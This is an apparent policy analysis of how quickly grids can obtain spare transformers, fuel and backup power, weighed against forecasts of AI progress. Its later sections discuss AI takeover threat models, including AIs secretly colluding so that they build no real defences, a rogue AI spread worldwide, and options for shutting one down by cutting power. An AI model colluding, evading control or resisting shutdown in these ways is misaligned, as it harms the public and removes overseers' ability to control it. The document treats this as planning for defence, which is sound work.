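Three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that Germany would build its first terminals to import liquefied natural gas by ship. The first opened at Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea coast, on 17 December, less than ten months later. In normal times, a terminal like this could easily take five years.

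A special law that took effect in June 2022 removed much of the permitting. Authorities could skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals, and the public had one week to inspect the plans instead of a month. Opponents could sue only in the highest administrative court, so there could be no appeals. The government also paid for the ship and made the project a national priority. Builders began work on the jetty in May, before the law was in force, and finished it in about six months.

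The law could not have provided the terminal's most complicated part, a ship that stores liquefied gas and turns it back into vapour. A shipyard usually needs two or three years to build one, but Germany chartered the *Höegh Esperanza*, which had been in service since 2018 and sailed to the site under its own power. The builders also extended an existing jetty and had to lay only about 26 kilometres of pipeline.

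If Germany had needed to order a new ship, faster permits would have left it with a finished jetty but no ship to moor there. Similarly, a grid operator with an approved site and funding would still have to wait behind earlier orders for a new transformer. The closest equivalent to the ship is a stored transformer that fits many sites, such as the RecX.

Germany could use this approach elsewhere, but each project would get less scrutiny. At the terminals, environmental groups objected to the loss of the assessment, and residents had little time to find problems in the plans. A government can defend that more easily for a few terminals in an energy crisis than for thousands of kilometres of power line. SuedLink, a German power cable that parliament declared necessary in 2013, is not due until 2028.

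### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut off nearly all of its 1.5 million electricity customers. After 100 days, only a little over half had power again. The island's utility announced in August 2018, almost 11 months after the storm, that it had reconnected nearly everyone.

Most of the damage was to poles, wires and towers, which are much easier to make than large transformers. The federal government paid for most of the repairs, and crews didn't need the permits that a new line would have required. But the island didn't have enough poles, cables and other parts. Everything had to come by sea, and utilities in Texas and Florida were buying the same materials after two other hurricanes. Mountain roads were blocked, and crews could reach some towers only by helicopter.

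Bad preparation added to the delay. The utility was bankrupt and had neglected maintenance for years. It hired a small Montana company under a $300 million contract, then cancelled it after a public outcry. It did not formally ask mainland utilities for help until the end of October, six weeks after the storm.

Florida's utilities already had agreements to share crews and materials when Hurricane Irma hit, ten days before Maria hit Puerto Rico. About 6.7 million Florida customers lost power, and nearly all of them had it back within two weeks. Irma did less damage to the grid, and crews could drive to Florida, so comparing the two recoveries isn't a fair test of the utilities. Still, such agreements cost little and can save weeks when roads and factories elsewhere are working normally. They would help less in a national emergency, when the neighbours would need their own crews.

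### What utilities can do within weeks

Utilities' existing operating procedures are the quickest protection against a solar storm. With a few weeks' notice of a dangerous period, a utility could rehearse them, bring lines back from maintenance early and decide which customers to disconnect if the voltage began to fall.

In *Urgent and Immediate Options for EMP Protection*, EIS Council, a non-profit group that promotes preparation for long blackouts, lists cheap steps that a utility could take at once to prepare for a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Utilities can store spare relays and computers, unplugged and in conductive bags or boxes, at the sites that would need them. They can put surge protectors on power cables, replace some network cables with fibre, and store shortwave and VHF radios for use when telephones don't work. The council also recommends keeping paper copies of equipment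 records and of contact details for the companies that move heavy transformers.

These steps would shorten the recovery, but they wouldn't prevent much of the initial blackout, and the council itself says they are far less effective than built-in protection. Suppose a utility has 2,000 relays and a pulse ruins 15 percent of them. If 20 technicians each replaced two a day, they could replace all 300 in about eight working days, as long as the spares and the correct settings were on site. Without spares, the utility would have to order relays at the same time as every other utility the pulse hit.

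Within weeks, utilities can also move spare transformers away from the ones they back up, if the new site has a foundation and the route is already clear. Governors can waive the paperwork for a heavy load, but engineers still have to check that the bridges can carry it. An emergency order also won't increase the number of Schnabel railcars. Utilities would probably do better to decide beforehand which spares should move first.

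Staffing would limit how many quick measures a utility could carry out, because the same technicians would be protecting relays, connecting generators and preparing transformers for transport. A utility that tried to do everything in the first two weeks might get less done than one that had chosen three or four jobs in advance.

### Generators, batteries and the 14-day target

Hospitals and waterworks can often rent generators within days, as long as only one region needs them. In a national emergency, these facilities would compete for a limited rental fleet. Buyers in 2026 can expect to wait roughly one to two years, and sometimes longer, for new diesel generators of two megawatts or more, because data centres order the same models for their own backup. Smaller standby sets usually take months, and shops keep portable ones in stock.

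A site can save time in an emergency by installing a connection point for a rented generator beforehand. An electrician may need days to connect a generator safely to a building that wasn't designed for one, but can do it in a few hours at a prepared site. A connection point costs far less than a permanent generator, though it helps only if a rented generator is delivered.

How long a microgrid can supply power depends mainly on fuel. The US military's guideline is that critical missions on its bases should be able to run for 14 days without the grid. Typical civilian microgrids fall well short. Those with batteries may last only a few hours at full load, and those with diesel generators usually have fuel for one to four days. A microgrid supplied by a gas pipeline can run for weeks if the pipeline keeps working, but some of the compressors that move the gas run on electricity.

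Suppose a hospital uses two megawatts. Diesel generators would burn about 140 gallons an hour to supply it, or about 13,000 gallons over four days and 47,000 gallons (around six tanker loads) over 14. Running on batteries alone for 14 days would take 672 megawatt-hours of storage, or more than 130 shipping-container units of five megawatt-hours each. A much smaller battery could be enough if solar panels recharged it, but a hospital rarely has room for enough panels to run everything.

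Reducing demand is often cheaper than adding fuel. If the hospital could run its essential wards on half a megawatt, and had a smaller generator that ran efficiently at that load, the four-day tank would last 16 days. For critical sites, the EIS Council similarly suggests running the most important equipment on rechargeable batteries, with a small generator and about 30 days of propane to recharge them. It also suggests keeping a full tanker truck on site, which could also fuel repair vehicles.

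A government can increase fuel supplies faster than any other part of backup power. It can fill tanks within days and reserve deliveries for hospitals and waterworks. Tanks, generators and switchgear take longer to add. Stored diesel degrades if nobody tests and treats it, so it may be unusable when a site needs it.

### Priority orders and other ways to shorten the queue

This table gives rough estimates for the United States of the time from the decision to act until a buyer receives a large transformer sooner than it otherwise would have.

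| Step | Time to first results | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a nearly finished transformer | Weeks to a few months | It has to fit the new site |
| Put a new order at the front of the queue | 7 to 14 months | Other customers wait longer |
| Repair or rewind a damaged transformer | 1 to 12 months | Extent of the damage, skilled winders |
| Add shifts at existing factories | 6 months to 2 years | Skilled workers, parts |
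| Order standard designs | 2 to 3 years | Utilities have to accept them |
| Build a new factory | 2 to 4 years | Construction, machines, training |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two relevant powers. The first lets the government place priority orders, which a company must fill before its other work. The company can pass the same priority on to its suppliers, so a late bushing doesn't have to hold up an urgent transformer. The second lets the government expand production through grants, loans and promises to buy.

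A manufacturer can move a priority order to the front of the queue, but it still has to build the transformer. Large transformers took 7 to 14 months to arrive before the pandemic, when queues were short, so that is a reasonable guess at how long a priority order for a new design would take. Redirecting a transformer that a factory has nearly finished for another customer would be much faster. American factories probably complete around 300 large transformers a year, or about 75 every three months, based on purchases in 2019 and the growth since then. Only some of those would suit the substations that had lost theirs.

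The law also can't force a factory in Mexico or South Korea to serve American buyers first, and domestic factories meet only about a fifth of American demand. For the rest, the government would have to bargain with other countries, some of which might face the same emergency. RMI notes that some countries still have spare capacity and suggests that the Department of Energy introduce their manufacturers to American utilities. That would be much easier before an emergency, since many utilities won't buy from a factory until they have inspected it.

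President Trump used the spending power in April 2026, when he made a formal finding that the country's capacity to make grid equipment was "dangerously limited". The finding allows federal support for factories, but it doesn't move any particular order forward, and much of the money would have to come from Congress. President Biden made a similar finding about transformers in June 2022, but little came of it because Congress didn't fund it. This time the Department of Energy already had $375 million, which it received in January 2026 for transformers and other grid equipment and materials, but that is less than the price of one large factory.

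Emergency money would raise output fastest at existing transformer factories. RMI recommends extra shifts and additional production lines, with federal help for training and for manufacturers who doubt that demand will last. A third shift could in theory raise a two-shift factory's output by half, but the factory would have to hire and train more coil winders, and its current winders would have to spend part of their time teaching.

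Repair can also save months when the damage is limited. At Metcalf, crews repaired the transformers and had the substation working again in 27 days. A transformer with burnt windings usually has to go to a workshop, where rewinding it may take six months to a year. The core and tank are often reusable, so rewinding takes less steel than building a new transformer, but it needs the same skilled winders and has to wait for the same heavy transport.

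### Building more than one of each design

American buyers order, on average, about 1.3 large transformers of each design, according to Pereira, who manages the Department of Energy's transformer research. This makes engineering a large part of the work. If a design takes an engineering team ten weeks, that is nearly eight weeks per transformer. If buyers ordered ten transformers of each design, it would be one week per transformer.

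Standard designs would save time in the factory as well, because workers get faster when they repeat a job. American shipyards in the Second World War built thousands of cargo ships to one basic design, and the average time to build one fell from about 230 days to about 42. Build times for large transformers would fall much less, because repetition doesn't make oil soak into paper insulation any faster and demand is in the hundreds rather than the thousands. But with a standard design, a factory could build common parts in advance, and utilities could trade places in the queue or share spares.

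These benefits would come slowly. Orders already in the queue have their own specifications, so a common design adopted in 2027 would mostly appear in transformers delivered in 2029 or later. Utilities also have reasons to prefer custom designs, which fit each site better.

Federal progress has been modest. The Department of Energy spent much of 2024 working with utilities and manufacturers to simplify specifications, but only for the small distribution transformers near homes, and by April 2026 only a few volunteer utilities were trying the results. The department was then still negotiating contracts for its nine research projects on flexible transformers, 16 months after choosing them. Cheung's *U.S. DOE Efforts to Accelerate Grid Innovations to Impact* puts the number of projects at eight by June. Contracting has taken longer than factories once took to deliver a transformer, so the programme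 won't help much in an emergency that starts soon.

### New factories

A transformer factory usually takes one to three years to build. Its winding machines take one to two years to obtain, but the manufacturer can order them during construction. The manufacturer then has to train workers and get its first transformers through testing.

Hitachi Energy, one of the largest manufacturers, is building what it calls the nation's largest factory for large power transformers in South Boston, Virginia. When the company announced the $457 million project in September 2025, a spokesman told the trade site Manufacturing Dive that construction would begin that year and that the factory "should be operational by 2028", with full production coming later. Behr (2025), in *Hitachi Energy plans Virginia transformer factory*, reported that it would open in the second half of 2028. Hitachi Energy (2026) broke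 ground on 29 June 2026, at least six months late. If the rest of the schedule slips by the same amount, the factory will open in the first half of 2029. The company already employs about 850 people at the site, so a factory on empty land could take longer.

In September 2026, Hitachi Energy announced a larger investment, a $528 million factory in Copiah County, Mississippi. Its chief executive, Andreas Schierenbeck, called it the company's largest investment ever in the United States (Mississippi Business Journal, *Hitachi Energy Expands With $528 Million Investment in Copiah Co*, 2026). The company plans to start construction in late 2026 and production in 2029 (吳, *日立能源豪擲逾 5 億美元 美國最大投資落腳密西西比州*, 2026).

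The Mississippi factory will make few of the transformers that are hardest to replace. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) reports that its products will range from 10 to 160 MVA, at up to 230,000 volts. Only the top of that range counts as large, and none of the transformers would suit a 345,000-volt or 500,000-volt substation. The factory could still help indirectly if it took orders for smaller transformers away from plants that can also build large ones.

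Suppliers of transformer parts have to expand too. Hitachi Energy plans to spend more than $330 million on a factory in Ontario for pressboard, the stiff board that insulates and supports a transformer's coils. The factory should be complete by 2028, according to Evertiq's *Hitachi Energy invests over $330M in transformer insulation factory* (2026). The company is also spending $106 million on a plant for transformer components in Tennessee. Without this extra supply, the new assembly factories might just compete with existing plants for the same insulation.

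Manufacturers have been cautious about expanding because they remember earlier booms that left factories idle. RMI estimates that American-made transformers cost 10 to 25 percent more than imports, or $1 million to $2.5 million more for a $10 million transformer. A utility may pay that to avoid a three-year wait, but perhaps not once waits are short again. NIAC considered more domestic production the best option for national security and made it a top priority. Buyers would have to keep the domestic factories busy in ordinary years for that capacity to be available in an emergency.

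### Could AI speed this up?

Agencies already use AI for some permitting paperwork. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed PermitAI, a set of tools that searches past environmental reviews and helps officials sort public comments. Other agencies use AI to draft and check routine documents. This should shorten federal reviews of new power lines, but those reviews took less than half of the SunZia project's total time, and work inside an existing substation rarely needs a federal review.

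Transformer manufacturers have used software for decades to find the cheapest combination of steel, copper and insulation. AI can now help read a buyer's specification, adapt an earlier design and prepare drawings, which could cut design time from months to weeks. If the factory were full, the buyer would gain little, because the finished drawings would wait for a build slot. But if engineering time rather than machinery were limiting the factory's output, faster design would let it build more.

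The core is the most automated part of transformer manufacturing. Some factories use robots to stack the steel sheets, and software controls much of the cutting and drying. Skilled workers still make large coils by hand, because every design is different and paper-wrapped copper is awkward to handle. Standard designs would also make this work easier to automate.

AI might help most with delays spent searching and calculating. Software could compare thousands of transformer records to find a spare that nearly fits, or check a heavy load against bridge drawings on several routes at once. Rail clearances can take nine months, so cutting even part of that time would matter. Engineers would still have to inspect old bridges whose drawings were missing or wrong.

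Utilities may be slow to use these tools. In his presentation for the Department of Energy, Cheung says that AI is essential for managing an increasingly complex grid, but that its adoption in control rooms depends on human oversight and rigorous testing. He also partly blames risk-averse institutions for slow change. Their caution is understandable, since a bad recommendation could black out a city, and an AI emergency would give operators another reason to distrust the software.

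Some people expect AI to do far more than this. They argue that once AI can do most engineering and management, and robots can do most manual work, industry could expand without waiting for people to learn trades. AI could guide untrained workers through each step, convert factories that make other things, and run robots that build more robots. Shortages of winders and engineers would then disappear, and output might double at least once a year.

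Even then, transformers ordered today would take a while to arrive. The factory that finishes 40 a year and has 100 on order currently has a wait of 30 months. If its output began growing today and doubled every year, it would produce 40 × (2^T − 1) ÷ ln 2 transformers in T years, reaching 100 after about 17 months. If output doubled every six months instead, the wait would still be about 13 months. Rapid growth therefore helps someone ordering three years from now much more than someone ordering today.

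A car factory can't easily switch to making large transformers, because it lacks cranes that can lift 400 tons, vacuum ovens and a high-voltage test hall. The companies that make this equipment also have order backlogs. People who expect fast growth could argue that AI would expand those companies too, and redesign transformers so that ordinary factories could build them in smaller pieces. They may be right in the long run, but each of those changes would take time to produce the first extra transformer.

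An industrial boom would also need a lot of electricity, and the new factories and data centres would order transformers before they helped increase the supply of them. AI is already increasing demand for generators in this way. If the boom came before an emergency, a country might enter the emergency with both larger factories and longer queues for equipment.

If AI systems caused the emergency, a government might have to shut down the ones running its factories, or refuse to trust anything they had designed until people had checked it. Manufacturers whose workers had lost the skills to work without AI would then be slower than they are now. A utility can count on AI to shorten next year's paperwork, but a spare transformer already in a warehouse would be usable even if no one trusted the software.

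## How much warning would an AI emergency give, and would hardening help?

If the US government started work in January 2027 on a reserve of 100 large transformers, the first would probably arrive in January 2031 and the last in mid-2033. Nobody knows whether that would be soon enough. Some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers during 2027 and others expect AI to change society slowly, but neither view includes a date for an emergency. Hardening would help most against people who misuse AI and against AI systems of limited ability. A system far more capable than its defenders could probably find another way to do harm.

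### Counting back from the date of need

Planners can work out when to begin by subtracting every stage of the work from the date they need it finished:

latest start = date of need − (decision + approval + lead time + installation + rollout time)

Suppose officials take half a year to decide on the reserve, Congress takes a year to fund it, the first transformer takes two and a half years to arrive, and factories then deliver 40 a year.

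| Stage | Years since the start | Date, starting in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide to build the reserve | 0.5 | July 2027 |
| Congress provides the money | 1.5 | July 2028 |
| First transformer arrives | 4 | January 2031 |
| Half the reserve is in place | 5.25 | April 2032 |
| Last transformer arrives | 6.5 | July 2033 |

The transformers go into storage, so installation adds no time, though moving one into place later would take weeks. Officials would have had to start in July 2023 to have all 100 in storage by January 2030.

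Doubling deliveries to 80 a year would get the last transformer delivered 15 months sooner but wouldn't speed up the first. If Congress provided the money in three months instead of a year, every transformer would arrive nine months sooner.

Some stages can also overlap. A government could use existing funds to pay deposits on build slots while Congress debated the full budget, which might save most of a year. If Congress rejected the budget, the government could probably sell the slots to utilities.

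### How fast AI is improving

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do, based on estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

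If the trend continued, the horizon would grow about 320-fold during a 30-month wait for a transformer, to roughly 8,700 hours, or more than four years of one person's full-time work.

ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the time horizon estimates could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date at which models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

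The writer Ramez Naam raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares estimates extrapolated from METR's work with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI were still improving at METR's rate, even a 41-fold error would mean that AI reached any given horizon only about 19 months later, which is less than the wait for a transformer. But Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If the true doubling time is a year, horizons will grow less than sixfold in 30 months.

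AI may also be speeding up AI research. The AI company Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

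### Fast and slow forecasts

METR's assessment was the main reason for a large change in one well-known set of forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a chance of under 4 percent that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

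The group had previously moved its forecasts later. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's, within 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found that progress had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasts moved later and then earlier within 19 months, which is less time than a large transformer takes to arrive. A government that cancelled or restarted its orders after each revision might never receive any transformers.

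Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, is even more worried. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. On either view, the example reserve might be needed before it had any transformers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slower change, and compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of social change. If they are right, a reserve finished in 2033 could still be in time for much of the change AI brings.

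But their argument applies better to hospitals and businesses than to attackers. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can use AI widely, whereas a criminal needs nobody's approval. Slow institutions also delay the defence, as the 15 years of work on the solar storm standard show.

### Why none of this gives a date

METR's trend mostly covers software tasks with answers that a computer can check. Models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even for software, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon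 would.

The horizon is hard to forecast even a few months ahead. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In November, METR reported 27 hours, close to Cotra's original figure, though it had by then added harder tasks.

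An emergency also depends on who can use a dangerous system, the goals of its users and of the system itself, and how well the safeguards work. It could come before any superhuman AI researcher exists, because a person who wants to attack a power company may need only a model that plans well and writes working code. It could also come years afterwards, or never. Fast progress justifies preparing early, but the timing rule can't use an extrapolated horizon as the date of need.

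### With one, three or ten years of warning

For the table below, we assume that officials start work as soon as they have a warning and go at the normal pace. In practice, they may spend much of the warning time arguing about whether to believe it.

| Warning | Transformers in the reserve | Other work that could be finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None, with Congress still debating the money | Rehearsed procedures, extra fuel, better-placed spares, screening at some substations |
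| 3 years | None, with the first a year away | Walls, blocking devices and shielded relays at a few of the most important sites |
| 10 years | All 100, with 3.5 years to spare | Blocking devices on thousands of transformers, shielded relays at perhaps half of substations |

Emergency powers would make the biggest difference with three years of warning. Suppose approving and funding the purchase took three months in total, and priority orders brought the first transformer 14 months later. Deliveries would then begin after 17 months, and at 40 a year the reserve would have about 63 transformers by the end of the third year. With one year of warning, even a seven-month lead time would bring only six or seven.

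Officials won't know in advance which row of the table applies. If the chance of an emergency is 10 percent each year, there is a 66 percent chance that none happens before the first transformer arrives, and a 50 percent chance that none happens before the last. If the yearly chance is 30 percent, these figures fall to 24 and 10 percent. The real chance probably changes from year to year, but the calculation shows why people who expect an emergency very soon should prioritize fuel and procedures over new transformers.

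A deliberate slowdown in AI development would make the slower measures more useful. Christiano wants one, and so does Lifland's group, mainly to give researchers time to make AI safe. If a slowdown delayed dangerous systems from 2028 to 2032, a reserve started in January 2027 would have about 40 transformers when those systems arrived, instead of none.

### What hardening could achieve

Most policies for reducing AI risk try to control which systems companies build and who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that such controls get harder to maintain as more groups become able to build a given system. It recommends also making society less vulnerable, through measures that avoid, defend against or remedy harmful uses of AI. A wall around a substation is a defence, and a spare transformer is a remedy.

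This argument is strongest for attackers with limited choices. A small group using a stolen or freely available model may know how to attack only one kind of target. If its plan depends on a long blackout, well-placed spares and backup generators could defeat the plan even after a successful first attack.

If other groups can copy a dangerous ability within a year of its first appearance, a utility that waits to see the ability before ordering a transformer will be far too late. Bernardi and colleagues' approach therefore works for equipment with long lead times only if governments act on forecasts, before anyone has shown that the danger is real.

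Hardening can also give leaders more time to respond. In their account of the RAND exercises, Smith and colleagues list identifying the attacker as a key need. A president has longer to do that if cities have two weeks of water rather than two days. Hardening also gives an attacker who threatens a blackout less leverage.

Some AI emergencies may involve a faulty system rather than a hostile one. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than operators can guard against the risks. If operators had to switch off a faulty AI system that they relied on every day, spare equipment and backup power would help them get through the disruption.

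Hardening also has benefits unrelated to AI. Suppose protection against storms, breakdowns and ordinary sabotage is worth 70 cents for every dollar a utility spends on spares. The reduction in AI risk then has to be worth at least 30 cents to justify the purchase. This argument is stronger for spares than for shielding relays against a nuclear pulse, because the shielding is of little use in ordinary years.

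### Attackers that can choose another route

A highly capable AI might attack something other than a well-protected grid. Suppose there are three ways to cause a disaster, with a 60, 55 and 50 percent chance of success, and hardening cuts the first to 10 percent. An attacker who knows only the first way now has a 10 percent chance of success, but one who can use any of the three can switch to the second and still have a 55 percent chance.

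The natural response is to protect against several routes at once. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls this kind of strategy "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for speeding up defensive technologies relative to those that help people do harm. A grid that microgrids can partly replace would fit this idea better than one that depends on a few huge substations.

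Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, also thinks the scenario gives AI's enormous new powers to only one side. In its pessimistic version, cancer and ageing are curable by 2029, so he thinks humanity should also have much better defences by then. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second strongest could at least fit buildings with air filters and sensors. He agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world.

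In *AI 2027*, the best AIs are secretly on the same side, so they could fail to produce any defence that would stop them, or produce a poor version. Buterin's reply therefore depends on defenders having strong AI that they can trust.

It also depends on the leader not getting too far ahead. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Buterin said that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio of power between competitors. With faster-than-exponential growth, a small lead gets proportionally larger, and a sudden breakthrough could let one side take over. For example, if two AIs both double in ability every year, one that starts 20 percent ahead stays 20 percent ahead. If the leader instead doubles every six months, it will be almost ten times as capable as the other after three years.

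Equipment that utilities install beforehand avoids part of this problem, because they don't have to trust an advanced AI to design or build it. But a wall or a spare from 2027 won't improve as attackers do, so it might help against the AI systems of 2028 and be nearly useless against those of 2032. It could still be valuable if the earlier attack would otherwise have succeeded.

### What else the money could buy

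A hundred spare transformers at $10 million each would cost $1 billion. Other defences might save more lives for that money. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes funding for protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures, as well as cyber defences for organisations that can't afford their own. If reusable respirators cost $40 each, $1 billion would buy 25 million. They could protect people from an engineered disease and would probably arrive sooner than the transformers.

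The reserve could end up costing much less than $1 billion, however, because transformers keep much of their value. If the government sold ten a year to utilities and bought ten new ones, it would get most of its money back, and no transformer in the reserve would be more than about ten years old. The government would still have to pay for storage and interest, with interest at 4 percent coming to $40 million a year. This would work only if utilities wanted the designs in the reserve.

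Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk, which suggests that extra money could do a lot of good there. But their argument covers every kind of resilience, so it doesn't show that the money should go to transformers rather than respirators or software security. The best choice depends partly on who is paying, because a foundation can choose freely among these options, but a utility that cancels a spare transformer won't spend the savings on vaccines.

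### Power for the wrong computers

A more reliable grid would also supply the data centres on which a hostile AI might be running, so some people might see a fragile grid as a crude way to shut the AI down. A rogue AI that needs the grid has some reason to leave it intact, at least until it has its own power supply, so hardening is less useful against an attack by such an AI.

A widespread blackout would be a very poor way to stop such a system. Large data centres usually have their own generators and fuel, and some have their own power plants. A blackout long enough to shut them all down would probably outlast the fuel at many hospitals and waterworks.

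More drastic options have similar problems. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three last resorts against a rogue AI that had spread around the world: a deliberate high-altitude nuclear pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight it. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), the study found none reliable, and each could do enormous harm to people. A pulse could destroy equipment that survivors needed but miss computers in shielded buildings or on the other side of the world. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for the start of a war.

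If a government used an electromagnetic pulse, shielded relays would help people recover afterwards without protecting unshielded data centres. Shielding the data centres would be harder to justify, since it would preserve the computers the government was trying to disable.

A grid's owners can still switch it off after hardening it. Spare transformers, walls and working relays make it easier to cut power and restore it later without lasting damage. Operators could disconnect a suspect data centre and leave a nearby hospital connected, if the two had separate supplies. If operators couldn't trust the control software, crews could open the substation breakers by hand.

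Cutting power to a data centre works only if someone knows where the hostile system is running, and Vermeer's scenario of an AI spread across the world is the hardest case. Someone would also have to stop the data centre's backup generators, which start automatically when the grid supply fails. Utilities and data centre owners could agree on a procedure and rehearse it now, without waiting for new equipment.
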